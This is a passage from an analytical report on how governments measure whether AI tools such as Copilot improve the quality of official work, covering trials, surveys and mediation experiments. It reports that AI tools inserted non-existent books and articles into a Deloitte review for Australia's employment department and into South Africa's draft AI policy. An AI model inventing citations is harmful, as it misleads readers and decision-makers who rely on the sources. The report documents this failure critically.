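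For each task, users recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The analysts used the difference as the initial saving, then counted all the time spent as a loss if the user had discarded Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

Suppose an official spends one hour on a briefing that she thinks would have taken three hours without Copilot. She has saved two hours. If she throws the output away, the department records a loss of one hour instead. It also records a loss of one hour if she would never have written the briefing without Copilot. The table shows the average hours saved per task and how much each correction took away:

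| Task | Before corrections | Removed for discarded outputs | Removed for extra tasks | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
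| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

For data analysis and editing, the second correction removed most of the saving. This correction is a reasonable way to measure time, since staff would otherwise have spent those hours on something else, but it is a poor guide to decision quality. An official who uses Copilot to check an industry's claims against trade data, which she would never have had time to do by hand, may have greatly improved the decision. The diary records her hour as a loss, just as it would an hour spent making images for an unnecessary slide. The department also asked how important each task was to the person's job, so a breakdown of the extra tasks by importance would help distinguish these cases.

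Even after the corrections, most kinds of task showed some time saved. But the department found no robust evidence that the savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. This is weak evidence against a gain, because productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department heard from only six such colleagues. Some users said they spent the time on policy and strategy. Others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime, which may be good for them but doesn't itself increase the amount of work done.

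### Speed and quality on the same task

To check the diaries, the department watched eleven people do short fictional tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy, with and without Copilot | Quality, with and without | Minutes, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4.0 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
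| Writing emails | 4.3 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 |
| Making a slide | 1.5 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 10:47 / 18:30 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |

Copilot users summarised reports much faster and wrote better summaries. They also made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but the slides were far less accurate. In Excel they were slower and their work was worse, although the diaries had recorded a time saving on data analysis. Each figure comes from two or three people, so one weak analyst could account for the Excel result, and Copilot has changed since early 2025. But the slides illustrate why an evaluator should not treat time saved as a sign of quality, because they would have counted as a success in a survey that measured only time.

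The uneven results matter because some work influences decisions much more than the rest. In the cross-government trial, the Government Digital Service found that policy teams had trouble with nuance and with sources that contained conflicting opinions, which policy advice often has to weigh. Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot helpful for simple tasks but not particularly useful for their main work.

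In an Australian trial that covered more than 50 agencies, 69% of survey respondents agreed that Copilot had made them faster and 61% that it had improved their work. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes the quality gains as "more subdued" than the efficiency gains. The percentages are shares of people who agreed, so they don't measure how large either gain was. Copilot's mistakes also reduced the time saved, because staff had to check and edit what it wrote. Up to 7% said it added time to some activities.

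In one of the Australian surveys, 61% of managers could not confidently recognise work that Copilot had helped to produce, perhaps because their staff had edited it well. Managers who can't recognise such work can't give it extra scrutiny or reliably judge how Copilot has affected the quality of their team's work.

Staff with Copilot at the UK Department for Work and Pensions rated the quality of their own work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than colleagues without it rated theirs. Users particularly liked the clearer and more professional writing. That helps in an email, but an official may be pleased with a fluent summary and not notice that it leaves out an important objection.

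### Stronger models, but no better work

These trials used the Copilot of 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models might solve the quality problem. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from an online research platform and had passed a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants. Each worked either without AI or with one of thirteen language models of different ages and sizes. The tasks included revising a financial report, analysing a statistical test and assessing contracts with suppliers.

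Participants earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an expert grader gave it at least 5 out of 7. Across all models, AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and earnings per minute, before bonuses, by 81%. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%.

To examine quality more closely, Merali took the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, and had the models do them alone as well. The average grades were roughly these:

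| Who did the work | Grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | 4.3 |

Models trained with ten times as much computing power earned grades about half a point higher when they worked alone. When people used the models, grades did not detectably rise with training computing power. People improved on the weaker models' work, but with the strongest models they did worse than the models would have done alone.

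Merali's explanation is that people can only improve work close to their own level, and that they bring much better work down towards that level. This fits the grades, but it does not explain why they would change a good answer.

It seems that many participants didn't recognise when the AI's answer was better than theirs. The pay rules seem a less likely explanation. A grade of 7 earned no more than a grade of 5, so someone who wanted the money for the least effort should have aimed for a 5. But with one of the strongest models, the quickest way to earn the bonus would often have been to submit the AI's answer unchanged, so laziness alone should have produced higher grades with better models.

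Another possibility is that participants never saw the model's best answer. Someone who asks for help with only one paragraph won't get a full answer, however capable the model is. On average, participants rated their use of the AI at only 3.59 out of 5. If so, they did not make good answers worse, and training them to hand over the whole task could help considerably. Merali ran the models through a website that could monitor their use, so comparing what each person received with what they submitted might settle the question.

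The samples may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement. The participants were spread over fourteen groups, so each group probably had about forty people, and the quality analysis used only some of their tasks.

Whatever the cause, better models mostly helped people work faster. Merali's participants resemble the official who skips an inspection once she has good advice, except that their work was no worse than work done without a model. A government therefore can't infer the quality of its decisions from the scores of the models it buys.

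These results are not enough to justify removing people from the work in ministries. The tasks took 20 to 60 minutes and included most of the information needed to complete them, whereas policy advisers often know things that are not written down. An average grade can also hide a rare but serious mistake, and catching such mistakes is one of the main purposes of human review.

### The case against productivity claims

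In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of AI, published a briefing on public-sector productivity claims. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, quotes the institute's warning that a single estimate can contribute to decisions "to spend billions". The UK government estimates potential savings and productivity benefits of up to £45 billion a year.

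The Institute's Imogen Parker sets out the main criticisms in *Measuring up* (2026). Most studies measure time or cost but not whether services improved. They seldom include the technology's lifetime cost. Some surveys, including the one in the cross-government trial, don't let people answer that a task took longer. Companies that sell AI influence much of the research, and few researchers return after a pilot to see whether the gains lasted.

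*NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Health Service's rollout followed a trial with 30,000 people and a reported saving of 43 minutes a day. According to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, a freedom of information request traced the figure to 86 case studies from people who had chosen to take part. Office Watch also says that nobody had measured the time and that a firm that sells Copilot rollouts had written the report. If that account is right, the purchase was justified partly by unmeasured savings reported by a small group of volunteers.

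Defenders of AI can reply that the usual measures also miss benefits, because they track time and documents but not whether the work is better. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, doubt that AI reliably raises productivity, but their argument partly supports this reply. They point out that an organisation will measure a large gain if it counts things AI produces easily, such as documents, and little or no gain if it counts things AI does badly. A department that counts only briefings would miss an improvement in the advice they contain.

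Parker accepts part of this. In the Institute's research, social workers thought that AI transcription could improve their care for clients as well as save them paperwork. She also describes how the Office for National Statistics adjusts public-sector output for quality, for instance by considering both the number of knee operations and how patients fare afterwards. With that adjustment, better care would count as higher productivity even if surgeons did no more operations.

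The reply is correct about the measures, but it does not show that quality has improved. Unmeasured quality can also fall, as it did with the slides. Some managers in the social work research suggested they might use the saved time to give each social worker more cases, which would raise output but could worsen clients' care. Quality is even harder to judge in policy advice, which has no outcome as clear as a patient walking without pain.

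### Few governments measure the effects

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* shows that governments collect little of this evidence. Of the 36 member countries with data, 35 used AI somewhere in government and 31 used it for internal processes. Thirteen used it in policymaking, compared with 11 of 33 in the previous survey. Only ten measured any effect of their AI systems, financial or otherwise, though half said evidence of potential savings informed their decisions to adopt AI.

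Neither Germany nor the United States took part, and the answers cover 2023 and 2024, so use is probably more common by now. The figure for policymaking is also a generous measure of uptake, because a country counts if it has any such use. The OECD's British example is a tool that searches what members of parliament have said on a subject. It could help officials anticipate objections, but its existence doesn't show that any policy improved.

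Some of the OECD's other examples come closer to measuring quality. South Korea's system for drafting procurement documents reportedly cut preparation time by 70% and achieved 99.9% compliance with procurement rules. Compliance is a better sign of good work than speed, but showing that AI raised it would require the compliance rate from before the system was introduced.

### Following the saved time to a decision

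If each member of a ten-person policy team saves 26 minutes a day, the team gains almost 22 hours a week. They could use that time to write more briefings, check the existing ones more carefully or go home earlier, and a survey of time saved would produce the same result in all three cases.

An evaluator could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning teams to three groups. One would work without Copilot, the second would have Copilot and use the saved time as it liked, and the third would have Copilot and reserve the saved time for checking evidence and considering other options. If the third group's advice was better than the second's, the reserved time had improved it. If both were equally good and better than the first group's, Copilot had probably helped in some other way. The Department for Business and Trade came fairly close to comparing the first two groups when it gave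 about 300 licences to randomly chosen staff. It would also have needed to randomly choose a similar group to work without Copilot, and to collect the same work from both groups.

The work should be real advice to ministers, on subjects of similar difficulty. Experienced reviewers would score it for factual errors, missing options and unsupported conclusions, without knowing which group wrote it. They should not rely on the same AI as the staff. Controlled trials of official work include the comparison group that most of the Copilot trials lacked.

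Departments may already have an indicator that is easier to collect, the share of documents sent back for correction. The Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes a tool that checks submissions before officials send them, and reports that the tool helps to avoid "documents being returned for corrections". Any department could count returned documents every month, and a falling share would be some evidence of better work. The share could also fall because the tool had tidied up the formatting, or because busy managers trusted polished prose and had stopped reading closely. Blind scoring of a small random sample would help to distinguish between these explanations.

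Monthly figures also appear sooner than formal evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade's trial of an assistant it had built itself ended in March 2025. The evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), appeared in September 2026, two months after a new department had replaced the old one.

Better advice still has to change what ministers do. An evaluator could record which option a minister preferred before reading the advice and which she chose afterwards, then check years later whether the costs and effects matched what officials had told her. Few departments will wait that long before renewing a software licence, so the quality of the advice is probably the best evidence they can get in time.

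## Official analysis and casework tested against a control group

Most of the Copilot trials had no comparable group of staff doing the same work without AI. Researchers have since run a few trials with such a control group, in policy analysis and in casework, where staff apply rules to individual people's cases. In two of these trials, users praised the AI, but the group that had it did no better than the control group on the measures the researchers compared.

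AI clearly helped in other trials, and the gains tended to be largest where the people or procedures in the control group had little information.

### Drafting questions about unemployment claims

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits, an official called an adjudicator decides whether the person qualifies. Workers and their former employers often disagree about why the job ended, so the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and several rounds can take weeks. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool that suggests topics to ask about and drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

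The tool used LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, which the researchers trained further on 46,000 examples from the work of adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. The claims contained sensitive personal information, so the state needed a model it could run on its own secure system. The results therefore apply to a model that a benefits agency could realistically have used, though much stronger ones existed.

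Eight adjudicators drafted questions for 200 historical claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator used the tool every other week, and the researchers randomly chose whether they started with or without it. Every claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts.

Six reviewers from the department's quality-assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, choosing the better one to send. They did not know who or what had written either draft. Some pairs included questions that the AI had written alone, or questions that the department had sent when it first processed the claim.

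All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. The reviewers tended to prefer the AI's own drafts to the questions originally sent. An agency that relied only on a staff survey and a comparison of the AI with past work would probably have adopted the tool.

The comparison with the control group was much less encouraging. Drafting took 4 seconds less on average with the tool (p = 0.8, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large four times in five). Reviewers had no significant preference between drafts written with and without it (p = 0.37). Adjudicators said the tool quickly confirmed that easy claims needed little work, but on complex claims they spent the time it saved editing its draft.

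| Drafts compared | Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against the original questions | 54% preferred the AI, 31% the original (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Staff without AI against the original questions | 56% preferred the staff's new draft, 26% the original (p = 0.001) | 105 |
| Staff with AI against staff without AI | No significant preference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
| Staff with AI against AI alone | Strong preference for staff with AI (p < 0.001) | 202 |

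### Why the original questions were a poor baseline

The second row of the table shows that adjudicators working without AI also beat the original questions, by 30 percentage points compared with 23 for the AI. Something about the trial other than the AI had improved their work, which explains most of the puzzle.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The department chose who took part, so these eight may have been better than the average adjudicator. They also worked without a backlog and had all the relevant information on one screen. Finally, people often take more care when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

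The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but they have different practical consequences. If the clearer screen made the difference, the department could get the same improvement without AI. If the lack of a backlog made the difference, AI might still help in a recession, when claims flood in and adjudicators have no time to be careful. Magesh and colleagues think the tool would probably improve quality under such pressure, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

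They also conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions. That seems too generous, because their reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's. Even its lead over the original questions comes from only 90 comparisons and isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Differences between adjudicators

An average can hide a benefit to some staff. Two adjudicators said that the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions per claim with it, and the reviewers strongly preferred these adjudicators' AI-assisted drafts (p < 0.001 over 96 comparisons). Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but not with it.

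If this result holds up, it matters a great deal to claimants, whose chance of getting benefits should not depend on which adjudicator handles their file. But the 96 comparisons cover only two adjudicators, who may not be representative. The researchers also chose this group based on what adjudicators said after using the tool, so they may have picked the two it happened to suit. A stronger test would identify less experienced adjudicators in advance and compare their drafts with and without AI.

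The researchers found little sign that staff trusted the tool too much or too little. Adjudicators submitted the AI's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost completely 1% of the time. Their edits improved the drafts, so they were clearly reading them. Because the researchers did not plant any serious mistakes, it is harder to know whether the adjudicators would have caught one.

With only eight adjudicators, the trial could easily have missed a modest gain in quality. Nobody sent the drafted questions to claimants or employers, so there were no answers or decisions to compare. Adjudicators who followed up asked 4.3 questions on average with the tool and 3.8 without it. The extra half a question might save a second round of letters or just give claimants more to fill in. A trial on live claims could measure the rounds of questions, the weeks until a decision and the share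 of decisions that judges reverse on appeal.

### Caseworkers who receive wrong advice

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps to 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. A control group answered alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers planted mistakes among the suggestions, varying the share that were correct from 53% to 100%, so the results don't depend on the ability of any particular model.

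The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time scored 27 percentage points higher. That is a large gain, but they would have scored at least 96% by copying the chatbot's answers. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, compared with 22% for the control group. As in Merali's experiment, people working with very good AI did worse than the AI would have done alone.

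To measure the harm from bad advice, the researchers looked at 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these right without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and about 20% with a wrong one. If those effects stay the same whatever the chatbot's overall quality, it would improve caseworkers' accuracy on these questions if it were right more than about a third of the time. The threshold is this low because caseworkers got most of these questions wrong on their own.

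More worryingly, a wrong chatbot suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group could answer unaided. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04, and they reported following about 70% of the suggestions regardless of quality. An agency therefore can't rely on its staff to notice when a chatbot becomes less accurate, for instance after the rules change.

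The 27-point gain probably overstates what a chatbot would add in an ordinary office. The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other outside tools, but caseworkers can normally look up a rule. Experts had also selected the best versions of the suggestions, and participants didn't have to decide what to ask. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but 76% on a sample that required written answers.

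The AI didn't save time here either. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without. Usage also tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of the chatbot in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, so even accurate advice may not reach many clients.

### Documents and data at a central bank

Policy analysis is harder to test than casework because its questions seldom have one right answer. The Central Bank of Ireland therefore tested two skills that the work requires, in a trial of 143 staff described in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). One group answered questions about the long reports that insurers publish on their finances and risks, and the other analysed a large insurance dataset. Everyone first did a practice task unaided, and then a random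 half of each group received an application built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The graders did not know who had used it.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.21 | 1.89 | 17% better |
| Documents: minutes | 33 | 50 | 34% faster |
| Data: score out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 12% worse |
| Data: minutes | 33.5 | 32.5 | Not significant |

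The Department for Business and Trade had seen the same split when it watched a few people use Copilot, but this trial was much larger and randomised. Even within the document task, AI users did well when the answer was in one part of the report but poorly when they had to collect information from all over it. The second kind of question is probably closer to policy advice, which often draws on many documents that disagree.

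The gain on documents may partly reflect longer answers. Two of the questions could reasonably be answered with "yes" or "no". Between a quarter and a third of the control group answered roughly that way and scored 0 or 1 out of 4. Fewer than 5% of the AI users gave such short answers, because the application supplied supporting detail by default. Some people in the control group may have found the same detail but not thought to write it down.

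The loss on the data task also needs some qualification. Staff chose which task to do, so the data task attracted people who were already good at it. The control group got 91% of the available points, so using AI could raise scores only slightly but could lower them a lot. About a quarter of the participants in each task dropped out, and participants reported their own times.

Models have improved greatly at data analysis since GPT-4o, so there is little reason to expect the 12% loss to persist. Evaluations should still score different kinds of work separately, because averaging the two tasks would have hidden both effects.

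An earlier experiment tested something closer to the advice that ministers receive. In *The End of the Policy Analyst*, Safaei and Longo asked two panels of retired senior officials to judge briefing notes, the short documents that analysts prepare for decision-makers. A person wrote some of the notes, AI wrote others, and the rest were AI drafts edited by a person. Only one panel knew that AI was involved, so the researchers could check whether knowing this affected the judgments. The AI's unedited notes were not useful, though the panels' comments suggested that they could supplement an analyst's work.

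That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because the language models of the time were far weaker than today's, but the design is still good. Repeating it with a current model and serving officials would be cheap, and would be more informative about policy advice than another survey of time saved.

### Evidence services for policymakers

A newer group of tools searches a fixed library of research and gives answers with citations. The World Bank built one, AVA, on more than 4,000 of its own reports. AVA links its claims to particular pages and declines to answer when the reports don't contain enough evidence. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied 2,764 people who had signed up, most of whom worked outside the Bank in governments, universities, charities and companies. They gave a randomly chosen 80% immediate access and put the rest on a waiting list.

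At the end of the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they said AI had saved them or how many extra pieces of work it had helped them produce. The group with access to AVA reported slightly less time saved. Yet 76% of the 118 AVA users who answered the final survey said it had improved the quality of their work.

Karnatak and colleagues also report that sustained use was associated with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved per week. This figure compares people who came back to AVA with people who used it once, so it depends on who chose to return. On the lower of the study's two estimates, the weekly hours that users said AI saved them fell in both groups, from about 5.5 to 4.6 for returning users and from 4.9 to 2.2 for one-time users. The 2.4-hour gap at the end exists because one-time users' savings fell further.

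AVA may still be a good tool. Among people still waiting for access, 80% had used another AI service in the previous week, compared with 24% of AVA users. The trial therefore mostly compared AVA with products such as ChatGPT, and both could be helpful even though it found no difference in time saved. Control groups in other trials will increasingly use AI too, because it is hard to find office workers who don't. AVA's main promised advantage is more trustworthy evidence, but the researchers did not compare the quality of the two groups' work. Only 11% of the people with access and 22% of the control group completed the final survey, which makes any comparison between them uncertain.

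A planned trial in Sri Lanka would examine government documents directly. Its registration, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026), describes about 60 mid-level and senior officials who draft or review policy papers. A randomly chosen half were to get an AI service that searches government documents and development agencies' evaluations, for about a year starting in September 2026.

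The main outcomes are officials' attitudes to using evidence, their views of AI tools and their own accounts of what they do in practice. A more informative secondary outcome is how policy documents use research, which the researchers will assess against written criteria. This will show whether the service changes what officials write, a later effect than most studies measure. But a document can cite more research and still recommend a bad policy, and the trial does not directly measure the quality of the policies.

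With 30 officials in each group, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect, one where the average official with the service scores higher than about three-quarters of those without it. A smaller improvement would be valuable to a finance ministry, but the trial would probably not detect it. Officials with the service may also share answers with colleagues in the control group, which would make the difference look smaller.

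### Three ways to grade policy analysis

These trials mostly avoid judging whether a piece of policy analysis is good, which is the hardest measurement problem. There are three main ways to judge its quality.

| Method | Problems it can find | Problems it can miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind expert review | Missing options, weak reasoning, unclear advice | False sources, and mistaken beliefs that the experts share | Days or weeks |
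| Checking the sources | Invented or misread evidence | Evidence left out, bad reasoning from real sources | Days or weeks |
| Checking predictions later | Wrong expectations about a policy's effects | Whether a rejected option would have worked better | Often years |

Blind reviewers can compare drafts directly, as in Colorado, or score them against fixed criteria, as in Ireland. Direct comparison lets experts weigh everything that matters to them without first writing it down. But it only ranks the drafts, and the better of two could still be poor. Fixed criteria let evaluators compare scores over time, though a badly chosen criterion can reward length, as seems to have happened with the Irish yes-or-no questions.

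Human review is also slow, and researchers have started using AI for it. *Sci2Pol* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to score a policy brief from 0 to 5 on four qualities: how well it captures the study it summarises, whether its claims can be traced to that study, how readable it is, and whether its recommendations are concrete. The model also receives the original paper and an expert's brief for comparison. This makes sense for a summary of one study, but most advice to ministers draws on many sources, has no model answer, and could faithfully repeat a study that is wrong.

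### Invented citations in an Australian report

Reviewers who judge only the text may miss problems they would find by checking the footnotes. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist passed on an academic's concerns that the report cited works that did not exist.

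Letters that DEWR, the department concerned, released under freedom of information law show serious errors in the report's citations. On six pages, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by another scholar that appeared not to exist. It gave a real article the wrong title and, according to the complaint, used it to support a recommendation that the article's argument went against.

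Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance released. Staff had used AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case, and the summary also contained errors. Few people would think of these finishing touches as analysis. The staff had training in responsible AI use and had reviewed the output, but they caught only some of the mistakes.

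Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since much of the work compared computer code with legislation and policy. But a reader who accepted the legal argument because of the books it cited was misled, even if the conclusion was correct. The department asked Deloitte to repay A$97,587, the final instalment of its fee. After a full internal review, Deloitte supplied a corrected version in September 2025. The page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another corrected version replaced it in February 2026.

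Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the country withdrew its first draft national AI policy in April 2026 after people found fictitious works in its reference list.

A citation to an invented book is fairly easy to catch, because anyone can search a library catalogue, and software could do most of the searching. It is harder to catch a real article cited for a claim it doesn't support, because somebody has to read it. A ministry could have someone read the sources for a random sample of citations in each report and publish the share that fail. If that share rose after the ministry adopted AI, it would be a clear warning that quality was falling, even if reviewers liked the reports more.

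### Refugee placement and predictions that came true

The third method compares what analysts expected with what happened, and the best example comes from casework. Switzerland assigns refugees to one of its 26 cantons, or regions, under quotas based largely on population. The usual procedure ignores where a person is likely to find work. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested a system that predicts each refugee's employment in every canton from information such as age, nationality and native language, then recommends a placement that fits the quotas. It is a statistical prediction model, unlike the chatbots in the other trials.

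Between January 2020 and June 2023, about 2,000 cases, each a person or a family, randomly received either the system's recommendation or one that imitated the usual procedure. Placement officers saw both kinds in the same format, did not know which was which, and followed 97% of them. The two groups had identical quotas for each canton, so the system could succeed only by matching people to places better, not by sending more people to places with plenty of jobs.

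Over the first three years, adults in the control group worked in 22.3% of months, and the system raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33). The effect grew with time. Three years after placement, at least one adult had a job in 47.7% of control cases, and the system raised this by 5.2 points. The researchers estimate that the government gained about 27 francs in lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue for every franc spent running the system, excluding development costs.

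This is a better outcome for real people, which is the last of the five steps. It is weaker evidence that AI improves officials' judgment, because the procedure that AI replaced used no judgment about employment. The lower end of the interval is also very close to zero, and some of the researchers had developed the matching method. But they registered their main analysis before receiving the employment data, which came from government records.

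The timing of the gains shows the value of checking predictions against results. The system predicted higher employment for its group throughout the trial, but refugees placed in 2020 and 2021 had no detectable gain, while those placed in 2022 and 2023 gained 3.9 points. Bansak and colleagues think the pandemic had changed the labour market so much that patterns from earlier years no longer held. They had warned in advance that this could happen, though they had not planned to compare the two periods. An expert reviewing the recommendations in 2020 would have had little chance of spotting the problem.

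Few policy predictions can be checked against a control group. A national tax change, for example, applies to the whole country. Researchers can use machine learning to estimate what would have happened without the change, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the model. The OECD cites a study that used this method for Britain's carbon tax, but also finds that the use of AI in policy evaluation "remains limited".

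Governments could make the check easier by introducing some policies in randomly chosen districts first, as India could with its monsoon messages. Analysts would predict the effect in advance, some with AI and some without. The Swiss results came more than three years after the last placement, so a ministry wanting such evidence about today's AI would have to start recording predictions now.

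## AI mediation and the success of international agreements

Better analysis in one ministry may do little about a problem that several governments have to solve together, so it also matters whether AI can help people reach agreements. Researchers have begun to test this.

In experiments, AI mediators have helped small groups of strangers agree, and in one case agree on the right answer. There is much less evidence about whether they help states agree. The most obvious signs of diplomatic success, such as the number of treaties or how often countries comply with them, could improve even if countries cooperate no better.

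### The Habermas Machine

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI system designed to write statements that people with different political opinions could all support. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who debate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

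A group usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had six steps:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's view.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick a winner.
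4. The system repeats this to produce several winners, which the members rank themselves.
5. Members privately criticise the top statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write revised versions.
6. Members rank the revised versions, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Members preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so in another experiment the researchers hid the members' criticisms from the model for some of the statements. Members ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

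To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts because the experiment had no round of criticism. The AI's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. The AI's advantage in speed was much larger, since it took seconds to write a statement and people took several minutes.

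The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. After AI mediation, scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions.

Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together, so the mediation itself seems to have helped. The mediator may not have to be an AI, however, because views converged by a similar amount on questions where the human mediator's statement won.

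Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and agreement rose again. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Unlike members of a typical citizens' assembly, the participants did not hear from experts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If everyone in a group shares a mistaken belief, the system may simply express it well. The experiments therefore can't show whether the groups reached better conclusions.

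Some critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think debate should be organised to produce consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen human relationships in democratic debate. A mediator can respond to Volpe's objection by also recording disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests statements that set out where a group agrees and where it still differs, which could become the agenda for the next discussion. Diplomats might find this more useful than a statement of shared values.

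### Agreement on the right answer

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three each had to choose the best of three job candidates, a task with a correct answer. Everyone knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also knew two facts that the others did not. The members' own information pointed them towards different candidates, so they could only find the best one by sharing what they knew, as with the clue cards in Han's puzzles.

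Some groups had no help. In others, an AI facilitator wrote either to the whole group or privately to each member. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The AI did not know which candidate was best. Groups unanimously chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 cases (33%) without the AI and 26 of 46 (57%) with it, whether it wrote to the group or to individuals.

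This is better evidence of good decisions than a rise in agreement alone, but the measure still partly reflects agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the AI made groups much more likely to be unanimous. If two members would have chosen correctly anyway, an AI that only persuaded the third would improve the score without changing the majority's choice.

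Better use of information probably explains some of the gain. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

In another experiment, reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to allocate money to charities, and their average satisfaction was 4.5 both with and without an AI facilitator. We can't tell from that figure whether the facilitator improved the allocations.

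### Bargaining with opposed interests

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation between parties who wanted different things, unlike the people choosing a job candidate, who all wanted the same result. In 164 online disputes, a person played a seller and an AI played a customer who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. Some disputes were mediated by another AI, some by an untrained person, and some had no mediator.

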